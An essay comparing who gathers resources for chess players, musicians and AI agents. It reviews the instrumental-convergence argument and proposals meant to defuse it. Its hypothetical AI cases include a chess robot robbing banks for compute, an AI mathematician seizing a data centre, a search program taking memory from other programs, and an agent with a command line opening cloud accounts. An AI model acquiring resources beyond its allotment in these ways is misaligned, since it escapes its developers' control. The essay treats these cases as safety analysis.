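# Who Acquires the Resources, Performer or Supporting Institution, in Chess and in AI

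## The question and the ideas behind it

A chess player who competes internationally needs coaching, money for travel and tournament fees, and a lot of time to study. Some players arrange all of this themselves, but for many others a federation, club or sponsor provides much of it. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by choosing its own actions, needs processing power (compute) whenever it runs. The company that developed the agent normally buys that compute.

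In both chess and AI, one party (the performer) does the work that people judge, and another (the supporting institution) obtains and supplies what that work requires (the inputs). A performer can be a chess player, a violinist or a program. Inputs include money, lessons, instruments and compute.

This division of labour bears on an old argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. The argument is that nearly any capable agent has a reason to acquire resources, whatever its goal. If this is right, chess players and chess programs have that reason too, and the question is what happens to that reason when someone else acquires the resources for them.

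### The convergent incentive

The argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, described several "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have unless something explicitly counteracted them. These include drives to protect themselves, to keep their goals unaltered, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

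Omohundro's standard example is a chess-playing robot, chosen because its goal is simple and seems harmless. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, argues that such a robot would seek resources because space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal. A system that cares only about chess also starts with no concern for the people it hurts in getting those resources.

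A later version of the example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is more specific about what the robot needs. The robot's utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms, and it would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors. It therefore forms the subgoals of getting compute and money. Nothing in the utility function counts against theft, so breaking into computers and robbing banks are among the ways to reach them. A human player needs much the same resources, but the example has no federation or sponsor to provide them, so the robot must find its own tutors or go without.

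The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully and gave it its usual name, instrumental convergence. An instrumental reason is a reason to want something as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Resource acquisition is the last of the five he discusses. Agents with very different goals have a convergent incentive to seek something when it helps with nearly all of those goals.

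Bostrom disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower sometimes resists. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet doing so serves almost everyone's purposes. Similarly, a violinist who loathes asking for donations has a reason unrelated to greed to ask for them if the next concert depends on the money.

### Useful, worth seeking, and sought

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument about resources to a single conditional: anyone who aims to play good chess, and would play better with extra resources, ought to try to obtain them. The conditional moves from the usefulness of resources to what the player has a reason to do. In the 2008 talk, Omohundro had already gone further, predicting that AIs "will want to acquire basic resources". Bostrom's thesis also moves from usefulness to prediction, in a single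 sentence that starts with what "would increase the chances" of success and ends with what agents are "likely" to pursue.

People often conflate three claims: that resources are useful to the performer, that the performer has a reason to seek them, and that the performer will seek them. Some of these can be true while others are false, and a supporting institution might affect one without affecting the others.

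An input is useful if a performer does better with it than without it, but the performer has a reason to acquire it only if that is a better use of effort than the alternatives. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia-style article, illustrates the difference with a plane ticket. A $20,000 ticket would get you to San Francisco, but you have no good reason to buy it if someone else sells one for $400.

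A little notation helps. Let $V(x)$ be how well the performer can expect to do with inputs $x$. Let $r$ be some additional amount, and $c$ the cost of obtaining it, measured in the same units. The extra inputs are useful if

$$V(x+r) > V(x).$$

The performer has a reason to seek them only if

$$V(x+r) - c > V(x)$$

and no other use of the same effort would do better still. For a chess player much of $c$ is time: an afternoon spent writing to sponsors is an afternoon lost to endgame study. When an institution hands over a fixed quantity of inputs for a task, that quantity, the allotment, is the $x$ from which the performer starts. An institution can therefore change the calculation in two places. It can raise $x$, so that a further $r$ adds less, and it can make $c$ higher or lower.

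Bostrom described several situations in which the second inequality fails. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own knowledge and may be indifferent to gaining more. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources may find that they aren't worth the effort. If an agent arrives late, competitors may already hold all the resources it could reach.

He also described the case where $c$ is close to zero, in which even a modest goal puts no limit on acquisition. His example is an agent that has to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but as long as the agent has nothing better to do, it keeps checking and acquiring the resources it needs to do so.

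It is disputed how commonly agents have reason to acquire resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to ask what instrumental rationality favours when an agent's basic desires are picked at random. Gallow found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's desires, but did not find that the agent's choices were more likely than not to promote resource acquisition. Much depends on whether the modelled choices include anything like gathering means now for later use, since that is where one would expect convergence to appear if it exists. This doubt concerns goals in general, whereas in chess or music we know the goal and nobody disputes that coaching helps.

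An agent with a reason to acquire resources will not necessarily act on it. It first has to notice the reason, which Bostrom expected to become more likely as intelligence increases. Arbital notes that a program will not see "acquire more computing power" as a useful strategy unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more resources. Training could produce the same behaviour without this understanding if developers add compute, results improve, and training then reinforces whatever policies went with the improvement. An ordinary chess program may have no such reason to notice. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that the program's goal means nothing outside the search space its designers defined. An agent that does see the reason may still care more about something else. Arbital treats convergence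 as a default to which designers can deliberately build exceptions.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), the only formal treatment among these early texts, models a universe divided into regions, each in some state $s_i$. An agent allocates a pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in each region depends on the resources allocated there. Its utility is a sum over regions, $U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i)$, and it chooses the feasible strategy that leads to the final state with the highest utility.

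In this model, more resources can only widen the agent's options, so having more never hurts. Resources have positive value whenever the best strategy includes an action that requires them. The agent will therefore take an action that enlarges its pool unless its utility function gives it a specific incentive not to. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also considered regions whose state does not affect the agent's utility. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it gains resources in such a region, uses up nothing permanently, and draws only on resources that the agent's main strategy leaves idle. They prove that adding a cheap lunch to the main strategy never lowers the agent's utility.

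The mathematics is sound and, by the paper's own account, not very deep. But the model defines its agent as whatever executes the best feasible strategy, so the agent never fails to notice a reason or to act on it. The model also has only one decision-maker. A sponsor could appear only as part of the agent's surroundings, so the model cannot settle what happens when a second party with its own aims acquires the resources.

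### Practices and institutions

Bostrom observed that people usually gather far more than they need, much of it for status, friends and influence. A chess player who seeks money may want it to improve their chess, or may just want money. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre named this difference in *After Virtue* (1981), also using chess as his example.

MacIntyre's central term is "practice", by which he means a coherent, complex and socially established form of cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. By trying to meet those standards, people realise goods that belong to the activity itself, and over time they extend both their abilities and their idea of what is worth achieving. Arts, sciences and games can all qualify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* acknowledges that the boundary is vague. Chess and farming are practices,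 but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not.

To explain the goods, MacIntyre imagines an adult who wants to teach chess to a child with no interest in it. The adult offers candy for playing and more for winning. This gives the child a motive to win, and an equally good motive to cheat whenever cheating would work. In time the child may come to enjoy the particular skills chess calls for and want to play well for its own sake. A child who cheats at that stage loses what now makes the game worth playing.

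The candy is an external good. It is attached to chess by chance, and there are other ways to get it. For adults, external goods are typically money, power and fame. They always become someone's property, and the more one person has, the less there is for others. Internal goods are available only to those who take part in the practice. Players compete for these too, but a finely played game also benefits the loser, and the whole community can learn from it.

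Money can therefore be both a prize and an input for a chess player. The child who has learned to love chess no longer has a reason to cheat for candy, but lessons still cost money. Omohundro's robot is an extreme case because it values money only as an input but still robs banks.

MacIntyre held that institutions acquire the money, in passages that Geoff Moore's *On the implications of the practice–institution distinction* quotes and applies to business. He wrote that institutions necessarily concern themselves with external goods. They acquire money and material goods, organise themselves around power and status, and distribute all of these as rewards. They could hardly do otherwise, because "no practices can survive for any length of time unsustained by institutions", though he thought this dependence also exposes practices to corruption. His claim concerns the survival of the practice.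 A gifted player with a board and a few books might do without an institution for years, but chess as a shared activity would not last without one.

Moore's example is a chess club. To play chess seriously, people need a club, and the club needs a committee and rules. Somebody must decide who may join and what fee to charge, enter teams in leagues, and choose who plays in which team. The club will win trophies or fail to, gain a good or bad reputation, and stay solvent or not. All this work concerns external goods and keeps the chess going. Ordinarily, members hardly notice where the practice stops and the institution starts, but they may when the committee raises the fee to attract "better" members and climb several leagues, at the expense of ordinary players who came to enjoy the game and improve as far as they could.

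A club differs from an AI developer in that its players pay the fees and can sit on the committee. Writers disagree about whether the committee's work is a practice. Moore holds that management is a feature of institutions, not a practice in its own right, and quotes a letter in which MacIntyre says that institutions "determine and enforce the division of labour". Peli Grietzer treats activities such as coaching and fundraising as "support practices", which maintain or supply another practice. Omohundro thought that the drives apply to committees and companies as much as to machines.

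Three views of the arrangement follow from these ideas. The defusing view is that leaving acquisition to the institution removes the performer's incentive to seek resources. The relocation view is that the incentive survives and now acts on the institution. The breakdown view is that a capable performer will not leave acquisition to the institution.

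## Who gathers the resources in chess and music

All three views start from a performer who leaves others to gather the resources. Few human performers have worked exactly this way, and most of those who have did so at particular stages of their careers.

### What a player and a soloist need

A professional chess player prepares for particular opponents. Much of the work goes into the opening, the first ten or twenty moves, because a player who has analysed a line at home can play it quickly against someone who has to think it through at the board. Players analyse openings with chess engines, programs that search for the best move, and with "seconds", strong players who assist them before and during an event. Like a chess player, a violin soloist needs lessons and time to practise, but the soloist also needs an orchestra, a hall and an instrument that may be three hundred years old.

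| Performer | Input | Who usually obtains it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess player | Coaching | Parents at first, later an academy, a federation or the player |
| | Travel and entry fees | Parents or the player; the federation for national team events; organisers for the stars they invite |
| | Seconds | The player or the player's manager |
| | Opening preparation | The player and the seconds |
| | Engine time | The player, now and then with a sponsor's help |
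| Soloist | Teaching | Parents, then a conservatoire, often with a scholarship |
| | A fine old instrument | A foundation or private owner, who lends it |
| | Hall and orchestra | The promoter or orchestra that books the soloist |
| Both | Time to practise | Parents for a child; for an adult, whoever pays the salary or fees |

Time differs from the other resources listed because nobody can buy it directly for someone else. A parent, a patron or a state can only relieve the performer of other work.

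### A champion's family

Gukesh Dommaraju, from Chennai in India, became world chess champion in December 2024, at 18. For much of his childhood, his family was his supporting institution. His father, Rajinikanth, is a surgeon, and his mother, Padma, is a microbiologist. DT Next reported that Rajinikanth stopped practising in 2017–18 to travel with his son, and that the parents drew on their savings and turned to crowdfunding. In remarks carried by Magzter, Gukesh recalled that his parents' friends sponsored him in 2017 and 2018, when the family was running low on money.

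The family supplied the time as well. Gukesh's parents took him out of full-time school after the fourth year, according to The Week's *Behind Gukesh's Candidates success lies tale of his parents' sacrifices* (2024). The cost $c$ of obtaining inputs in the earlier inequality remained. The father lost surgical work, and the boy spent his hours on chess. Other families make similar efforts. At a Chennai chess academy, one father told Michigan Public (2025) that his six-year-old does an hour of chess before school and another hour with a coach afterwards, then homework and bed.

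Sponsors came late for Gukesh. In September 2023, at 17, he ended Viswanathan Anand's 37-year reign as India's top-ranked player. Days later, Rediff (2023) reported that he still had no sponsor and was living on prize money and crowd-funding. He did have institutional coaching by then, from an academy that Anand, a former world champion, had founded with the investment firm WestBridge Capital in 2020. According to ChessBase India, Gukesh later credited both the academy and government support.

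He won 114.5 million rupees in prize money with the title, and the chief minister of his home state of Tamil Nadu gave him another 50 million. Tabla's *Years of struggle and sacrifice pay off* expected companies to give him money too. An extra few hundred thousand rupees would surely have helped his chess more in 2017 than in 2025. Outside support grew as he needed it less, and his family covered the earlier shortfall.

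### The state as patron

A promising Soviet player could rely on much more support. In 1925 the Soviet government paid for a major international tournament in Moscow. *Masterpieces and Dramas of the Soviet Championships* (Voronkov, 2022) calls it the first tournament that any state sponsored directly. From 1948 grandmasters and masters received stipends so that they could concentrate on chess without worrying about money. By 1980 some of the country's special sports schools for children had chess programmes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The 'sanctum sanctorum' of Russian chess*.

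*Storming Fortresses* (Hudson, 2013) traces how Soviet officials promoted chess first as training for soldiers, then as a way to raise the cultural level of workers, and later as proof that Soviet culture was superior. None of these aims required any particular player to enjoy the game, although many plainly did.

Some figures on pre-war support come from a hostile source, Fedor Bohatirchuk, a Ukrainian master and radiologist who had emigrated to Canada. He wrote to the British magazine *CHESS* in 1949, and *Pachman, Bohatirchuk and Politics* (Winter, 2003) reprints much of the quarrel that followed. Bohatirchuk wrote that before the war a young master without any special education could earn 2,000 roubles a month, as much as a university professor. By his account, Mikhail Botvinnik, whom the state had picked out early and who became world champion in 1948, prepared for big events at expensive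 resorts with a personal trainer and never had to think about money.

The Czechoslovak master Luděk Pachman called the letter a collection of untruths and half-truths and its writer a traitor. He insisted that Botvinnik was a working scientist who rarely had time for tournaments. But he agreed that masters who organised and popularised chess earned a good living from it. He contrasted them with Western champions who played for money in cafés, and with a French master who lost his job every time he wanted to enter a tournament. Since two such bitter opponents agreed that Soviet masters lived comfortably, they probably did.

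Support on this scale gave officials power over the players. Bohatirchuk wanted to play one tournament a year, during his annual holiday. In 1937 a party official lectured him for refusing to play more, and he soon gave up competitive chess. After the war the state let its leading players travel abroad, a privilege few other citizens had, and could withdraw it after one careless remark. Voronkov says they became "highly dependent on the state". Bohatirchuk also accused them of colluding on its behalf. The players had little reason to look for other sources of money, and almost none existed.

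### Computers and friends in Sofia

In 2010 Anand defended his world title in Sofia against the Bulgarian Veselin Topalov. Both players talked unusually freely about their preparation.

Topalov's side paid for a cluster of 112 processor cores running a special version of Rybka, then a leading engine, whose makers held back the public release of the new version. Datta, in *CHESS #630*, put the price of the cluster and the exclusive rights at more than 110,000 euros. Chess Daily News' *Kramnik, Kasparov helped Anand win world championship* reports that Topalov confirmed a figure close to 100,000. The team also had time on a Blue Gene/P supercomputer with 8,192 processors, according to Chess Daily News' *Topalov training with super computer Blue Gene P*. Topalov explains there that he and his manager had decided to look for additional resources.

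Sources differ on who supplied the supercomputer. According to ChessBase, the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences and Sofia University operated it. ChessBase's *Anand's helpers in Sofia* (2010) credits the Bulgarian government with assistance, while Radosław Wojtaszek, one of Anand's seconds, wrote in an article translated by Chess in Translation that IBM had made it available. All of these accounts could be partly right. Either way, Anand and his manager had sought out the resources, and large institutions provided them.

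Anand had four regular seconds, the same four as in his previous title match, and eight-core computers. Most of his other helpers approached him. In ChessBase's *Anand in Playchess* (2010), he says that Magnus Carlsen, then the world number one, contacted him and spent a couple of days playing practice games with him. The former champion Garry Kasparov also contacted him, and checked a list of opening questions against his own notes. Another former champion, Vladimir Kramnik, telephoned a mutual friend after midnight during the match to complain about Anand's openings, and the friend put the two in touch. The young grandmaster Anish Giri also played training games with Anand.

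When Anand's team learned of the cluster, they borrowed a much more powerful computer for the whole match from a man connected with another engine, Hiarcs. They also tried to avoid positions that a big computer could analyse to the end. So even a player with this much help from friends wanted more compute as soon as he heard what his opponent had. The function $V(x)$ in the previous section did not account for the way the value of a player's inputs in a match depends on what the other player has.

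Anand won 6½–5½. Wojtaszek took the result as a victory for human ideas over the supercomputer, but a match decided in its last game is weak evidence for that, and Wojtaszek was on the winning side. Anand thought good hardware must help a player, but said that he often couldn't get the answers he wanted from it and that using it could make him afraid to play his favourite lines. Kasparov and Kramnik, by contrast, gave him reasons he could use at the board.

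Neither Anand nor Topalov relied on a federation to acquire his resources. Topalov's manager, Silvio Danailov, said in an interview translated by Chess in Translation that Anand had asked for an extra 300,000 euros to play in Sofia and got 100,000 from FIDE, the world chess federation. This account comes from the rival side, but it would not be odd for a champion to ask for extra money to play in his opponent's home country.

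### Violins on loan

Soloists usually depend on someone else for their instrument because it is so expensive. The dealer Tarisio says in *The ‘Rivaz, Baron Gutmann’ Stradivari, Cremona, 1707* that even the most successful soloists find it nearly impossible to own a violin by Antonio Stradivari, and that a system of foundations and trusts has grown up over the past half century to lend them. A dealer has an interest in saying so, but Michigan Public (2023) reports much the same.

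The Sasakawa Music Foundation in Tokyo, until recently called the Nippon Music Foundation, is one of the lenders. It owns 20 instruments by Stradivari and two violins by Guarneri del Gesù, and lends them to musicians free of charge. The Nippon Foundation supports it, with occasional help from private donors.

A violinist must still do a good deal to get and keep an instrument on free loan. The Sasakawa Music Foundation requires candidates for a long loan to be 35 or younger and to send two letters of recommendation, three recordings and a schedule for the past and coming year, according to its *About Instrument Loan Program*. A committee made up largely of musicians selects the borrowers, and the foundation decides which instrument each one gets. The loan runs for five or seven years. The borrower must collect the violin in person in Tokyo, take it to one of eight approved workshops every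 three months, and pay for the travel each time. The Canada Council for the Arts runs a similar instrument bank, and young musicians compete for its instruments every three years (Sadler, 2016, *Canada Council Musical Instrument Bank*).

A violinist therefore spends some effort on acquiring an instrument, but filling in an application every few years is much less work than raising several million dollars. Isaac Stern, a famous soloist, had owned a Guarneri violin, the "Ysaÿe", since 1965. The Sasakawa Music Foundation bought it from him in 1998 and lent it back to him for the rest of his life.

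### Haydn's oboes

Joseph Haydn came closer than any modern soloist to having everything provided for him. In 1761 he entered the service of the Esterházys, an immensely rich noble family in Hungary. His contract, printed in English in Hadden's *Haydn*, gave him 400 florins a year and meals at the officers' table. In return, he had to write whatever music the prince ordered and keep it for the prince's sole use, and he could not compose for anyone else without permission.

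Haydn was paid well, and his pay rose over time. Landon (1983), in *Haydn and Eighteenth-Century Patronage in Austria and Hungary*, cites receipts showing that Haydn at first secretly received an extra 200 gulden (florins) a year, apparently to spare the feelings of his elderly superior. For comparison, an ox cost ten or twelve gulden. By 1775 his salary and allowances came to almost 962 gulden, the third highest income at court, after the estates' chief administrator and the physician.

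The orchestra mattered at least as much. Haydn could write music overnight and try it out with the players in the morning. He said that as their conductor he could experiment, observe what produced an effect and be "as bold as I pleased". He also complained that he could not get leave to go to Vienna for even one day.

But Haydn still needed the prince to approve and pay for instruments, even when he had found the supplier himself. In December 1766 he passed on a complaint from his players to Prince Nicolaus that the orchestra's two oboes were so old that they were collapsing and no longer held their pitch. He named the best maker in Vienna, explained why good oboes took so long to build, quoted the lowest price, 8 ducats, and asked for permission to order. According to an editor's note in *The Collected Correspondence*, the Esterházy archives contain no record that the maker ever built them.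 The three receipts it cites from the following months are for mouthpieces and the repair of an English horn.

Haydn also made requests for other people, since musicians could petition the prince only through him or his superior. The court copyist Anton Adolph, who earned 12 gulden a month, petitioned for himself in 1763 and attached a bill for 3,328 pages he had copied since May using his own ink. The petition failed, and he ran away the next year. His successor, Joseph Elssler, had no more success with the prince, so Haydn used his own money to hire him to copy the music Haydn was sending abroad.

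Nicolaus died in 1790 and left Haydn a pension. The new prince dismissed the orchestra, and Haydn set off for London at the invitation of the violinist and impresario Johann Peter Salomon.

### Becker's support personnel

Adolph is not on any list of the Esterházy musicians. The sociologist Howard Becker wrote about people like him in *Art Worlds* (1982). Becker argued that every work of art depends on many people working together, but that we call only one or a few of them artists and treat the rest as "support personnel". One of his examples is the old groom whom the novelist Anthony Trollope paid an extra £5 a year to wake him and bring him coffee so that he could be at his desk by half past five each morning. Trollope thought he might owe his success to the groom more than to anyone else. Support personnel also include makers of instruments and paint, copyists, printers and stagehands.

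In Becker's view, the line between artist and support personnel is a matter of convention, so it can move. Sound engineers in popular music were once considered technicians, but some later came to count as artists. At the Esterházy court, Haydn was support personnel when Prince Nicolaus performed on the baryton, a bowed instrument rather like a viola da gamba. Hadden counts 175 pieces that Haydn wrote for it.

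Support personnel also have their own interests and standards, which limit what the artist can do. An artist who wants something that support personnel can't or won't supply must do without it, train new people, or do the work alone. The American composer Harry Partch wanted a scale with 43 notes to the octave, which ordinary instruments could not play. He built his own instruments and taught people to play them, which took time he could have spent composing. Most composers can write for orchestras that already exist, so it is easy to overlook that an orchestra is a resource.

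*Art Worlds* shows well how many people a performance needs, but its term "support" covers too many kinds of help to settle who acquires the resources. For example, the groom who brought Trollope his coffee counts as support, even though Trollope himself paid him.

### Players who bargained for themselves

Bobby Fischer is the usual counter-example. In 1972 he was due to play the Soviet champion, Boris Spassky, in Reykjavik for a prize fund of $125,000. He also demanded a share of the gate receipts and did not turn up for the opening ceremony. He flew to Iceland only after Jim Slater, a London financier, offered to double the fund. Spassky had a team of seconds and the support of the Soviet state, while Fischer had one official second, the priest and grandmaster William Lombardy.

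This is a poor example of the convergent incentive at work in a player without an institution, because the extra money could do nothing for Fischer's play in Reykjavik. It was mostly an external good in MacIntyre's sense, a reward for playing and a measure of what the organisers thought he was worth. He also would not do just anything for money. In 1975 he gave up his title, and his part of a far larger purse, because FIDE would not accept all his rules for the next match.

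Kasparov went further and replaced the institution. In 1993 FIDE chose Manchester to host his title match against the English grandmaster Nigel Short. The players objected that nobody had properly consulted them, left FIDE, and set up a Professional Chess Association to run the match themselves. They played in London with *The Times* as sponsor. FIDE stripped Kasparov of its title and held its own match, and chess had two rival champions until 2006.

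The players had a financial motive for leaving FIDE, which, according to Danailov, normally took 20% of the prize fund. But somebody still had to find sponsors, book halls and settle rules, so Kasparov helped to found another organisation. It won the backing of the chip maker Intel, lost it, and faded away within a few years.

### Computer chess

Chess engines need inputs too, but they obtain none of them. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, a long-running series of online tournaments, the organisers run every program on machines they supply. They choose the processors, memory and time limits, and provide graphics cards for the engines that need them. The only input a program manages is its time, which it can divide among its moves but cannot increase.

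Other events have let programmers bring their own hardware. The organisers of the World Computer Chess Championship limited every program to eight cores in 2009, after entrants began bringing clusters. They dropped the limit a year later and added a separate contest on identical machines. Without a limit there is certainly a race for compute, but it is between the programmers, not the organisers.

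Stockfish, one of the strongest engines in the world, is a free program that volunteers develop, with no company to buy the compute they need. Since 2013 other volunteers have lent their idle processors to a testing system, Fishtest. When someone proposes a change to the code, the volunteers' machines play thousands of fast games between the changed version and the current one. After each batch of games the system compares two hypotheses, that the change gains $e_1$ points of playing strength and that it gains only $e_0$, by computing

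$$\mathrm{LLR} = \ln\frac{P(\text{results} \mid e_1)}{P(\text{results} \mid e_0)}.$$

The test ends with a pass when this number rises above $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ and with a failure when it falls below $-2.94$, which keeps the chance of error at about 5% in either direction. Most changes that pass must then pass again in slower games. Bad changes tend to fail quickly, which frees the machines to test the next one. The developers therefore have good reason to want more processors and to use them efficiently, while Stockfish only plays the games.

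The chess engine has gone from its first version to the top of the ratings lists without acquiring any resources itself. Human performers come closest to this as children, when their parents gather the resources, and in salaried posts like Haydn's or a Soviet master's. Those still building a career apply for loans and live off prizes, and those at the top often direct the search themselves, with help from managers and seconds. Even the best-supported adults still had to recognize what they lacked. Haydn and his players could hear that the oboes were failing, and Anand's team saw that they needed a bigger computer. In computer chess, the programmers also work out what the engine lacks.

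## The case that the performer's incentive disappears

The defusing view extends what is true of Stockfish to far more capable performers. Its supporters can admit that more compute would help the performer, but they deny that the performer has a reason to acquire it.

### What a chess program can choose

The argument from available actions starts from the fact that a chess program can divide its clock time among its moves but cannot add to its time or its hardware. Let $A$ be the set of actions a performer can choose from. The program chooses the action in $A$ that gives it the best chance of winning, and obtaining hardware is not in $A$. It would play better on a faster machine, so $V(x+r) > V(x)$ still holds. But it cannot get one at any cost $c$, so it has no reason to try.

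Under this argument, Omohundro's drive to use resources efficiently still applies, and a program that divides its time sensibly is an example of it. With a fixed allotment, a program can get more out of the hardware only by using it carefully.

Responsible Intelligent Systems argues that a chess program's goal, by definition, means nothing outside the game. This holds whether the program uses hand-written rules, neural networks or evolutionary methods, and however much computing power it has. The post concedes that a program whose search space extended beyond chess would find the strategies Omohundro described. It compares such a program to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants. If someone taught that drone chess, the post says, it would be no surprise if the drone killed its opponent.

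Readers of Omohundro's paper had a similar argument on an internet forum. One called its prediction about chess programs false, because these programs play better than any human and have a simple goal, yet don't try to acquire anything and wouldn't even with infinite computing power. Others replied that chess programs were a misleading example, because a program that searches through future positions can't represent anything beyond the board. They argued that the more an agent can perceive and model, the more likely it is to find a route its designers didn't intend. The objector answered that in that case the paper's condition, "sufficiently powerful", meant a kind of system that nobody had built or tried to build. The objector also said that humans pursue goals only within limits, and that someone with no food at home, for example, doesn't kill the neighbour for dinner.

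A later discussion produced a counter-example. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, stores the positions it examines in memory. Suppose the programmer forgets to set a limit and the search fills the machine's memory. The operating system may then shut down other programs to free some up. The search can now examine more positions and play better, so training could reinforce a habit of searching very widely early in the game. The program would have gained memory from other programs without having any action for acquiring memory or representing those programs at all. The person who proposed this admitted that in AlphaZero's actual design the benefit might be too noisy for training to pick up. Someone else pointed out that a simple cap on memory would prevent it.

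The argument from available actions is right for an ordinary chess engine, except when a memory cap is missing. It applies much less to an AI agent with a command line and a web browser, because such an agent can start extra processes or sign up for a trial account with a cloud provider. Those actions stay in $A$ however generously the developer supplies the agent. Haydn's contract both provided for him and restricted his outside work. A developer that relies on this argument likewise needs both to pay for the agent's compute and to restrict what the agent can do.

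### Promoting mathematics mathematically

In *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay in The Gradient on how to give AI systems values that suit human life, Peli Grietzer describes an agent that could take resources but would have no reason to. The convergent incentive to acquire resources is supposed to hold whatever an agent's goal is. Grietzer replies that rational people don't aim their actions at final goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't either. People fit their actions to practices, an idea Grietzer takes from MacIntyre, and they "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician advances mathematics by doing mathematics well, and a friend deepens a friendship by being a good friend.

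The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that mathematics that is good in one way, such as an elegant proof, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in other ways, and that the best results belong to a larger story that keeps producing good work. If so, a mathematician who does excellent work today is usually also doing what is best for future mathematics. Grietzer restricts this claim to mathematical actions, which excludes bribing a minister to found ten institutes, even though that might do more for mathematics than any theorem.

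Grietzer has a practical reason for the restriction. Scientists who try to spread the truth by submitting research let a whole community judge which contributions deserve to last, while those who use propaganda, threats and bribery impose their own guess about where the subject should go. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's point that a community of scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably resort to propaganda, threats and bribery.

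An AI mathematician trained to promote mathematics mathematically would therefore try to influence the future only by contributing excellent work. Seizing a data centre would not count as doing mathematics well, just as stealing the opponent's queen does not count as playing chess well. The agent could still gain resources by impressing people, which Grietzer explicitly allows. Gukesh earned his prize money this way. Some of the incentive to gain resources therefore remains as another reason to perform well, and few institutions would object to that.

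It is hard to say where doing mathematics ends. Grietzer asks whether a mathematician is practising mathematics when she picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office or buys amphetamines. As a step towards a proof, an AI mathematician might open a programming console, search the web for new papers, or harvest the Earth for compute. Chess has the same difficulty. Studying an opening with an engine is surely part of a modern player's chess. Anand's team borrowed a much more powerful computer for a match in Sofia, and it is less clear whether that counts. Grietzer considers such questions complex but not meaningless, and rates the prospects for a safe AI mathematician as "good, but not simple".

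The proposed remedy is to pair the practice with a support practice such as fundraising. Each support practice would have its own standards, just as couples' therapy does, even though therapy depends on the couple's relationship without being part of it. Grietzer suspects that a practice's boundaries are most stable when it is paired this way. One plausible reason is that a mathematician with a good funding office has little excuse to count fundraising as mathematics. This is the most attractive version of the defusing view, because an institution that supplies the inputs also helps to keep the performer's idea of its own job narrow.

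A support practice needs limits too, since an AI therapist might strip a planet of resources for the sake of one couple. Grietzer looks for those limits in virtues such as honesty and kindness, which apply to everything an agent does, and offers a decision rule for an agent that has them. The rule adds two values:

$$U(a) = f(\text{quality of act } a) + g(\text{expected quality of later acts, given } a).$$

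Both $f$ and $g$ have an upper limit, and the limit on $g$ is lower. The agent will accept a slightly worse act now if doing so greatly improves what comes later, but it won't accept a much worse act now, however large the later benefit.

Suppose we apply the rule to an AI mathematician, with "quality" meaning mathematical quality. To illustrate with invented numbers, let $f$ range from 0 to 10 and $g$ from 0 to 3.

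| Option | Present act (at most 10) | Later acts (at most 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a good proof | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Write an exposition that will make later proofs better | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Abandon the proof and seize a data centre | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The agent writes the exposition instead of seizing the data centre. The data centre might make a thousand later proofs possible, and an agent that simply added up their quality would seize it. Under this rule, all those proofs together add at most 3 points, too few to make up for seizing the data centre, which scores 7 or 8 points less than the exposition in the present.

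The result depends on the seizure scoring 0. If the rater treats the seizure as an early step in a brilliant proof and scores it 8, the total becomes 11 and the agent takes the data centre. The rule therefore cannot settle where mathematics ends, because applying it requires already knowing that. It works better when the quality is honesty or kindness, since theft scores badly on those whether or not it counts as mathematics. The Gradient essay also sketches how one might train an agent along these lines, but it doesn't report any agent that follows the rule.

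### Tasks with an end

The engineer Eric Drexler reached a similar conclusion from software development, without requiring AI systems to have any virtues. His report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), argued that researchers had modelled advanced AI too closely on a mind with goals, and proposed thinking of it as a collection of services. In an earlier talk, EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". Sotala (2020) gives a fuller definition, in which a service also delivers bounded results.

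Drexler's favourite example was translation. A first-rate translator needs to know about sport, history, chemistry and human motives, and Google trained its translation systems on tens of millions of pairs of sentences. Yet the task stays narrow, because the system only takes in one string of text and produces another. The training data, the measure of success and the limits on resources together set the task's scope, without anyone having to write a formal definition of translation.

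People usually acquire resources to prepare for something later. Gukesh's father gave up surgical work to support his son's chess career when it was still years away, and a violinist applies for the loan of an instrument to play next season's concerts. An AI translation service has no later work to prepare for. Once it has returned the text, it has no use for spare compute, so extra inputs are useful only for what they add before the task ends.

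Extra resources may still be useful in a bounded task. Bostrom's agent had only 32 paperclips to make, but it kept gathering resources to check its work. A translator could likewise recheck a sentence indefinitely. Bounding the result is therefore not enough, so Drexler's definition of a service also limits time and resources. This makes part of his conclusion true by definition, because a system that took more compute than it was allotted would no longer count as a service, but an engineer still has to enforce the limits.

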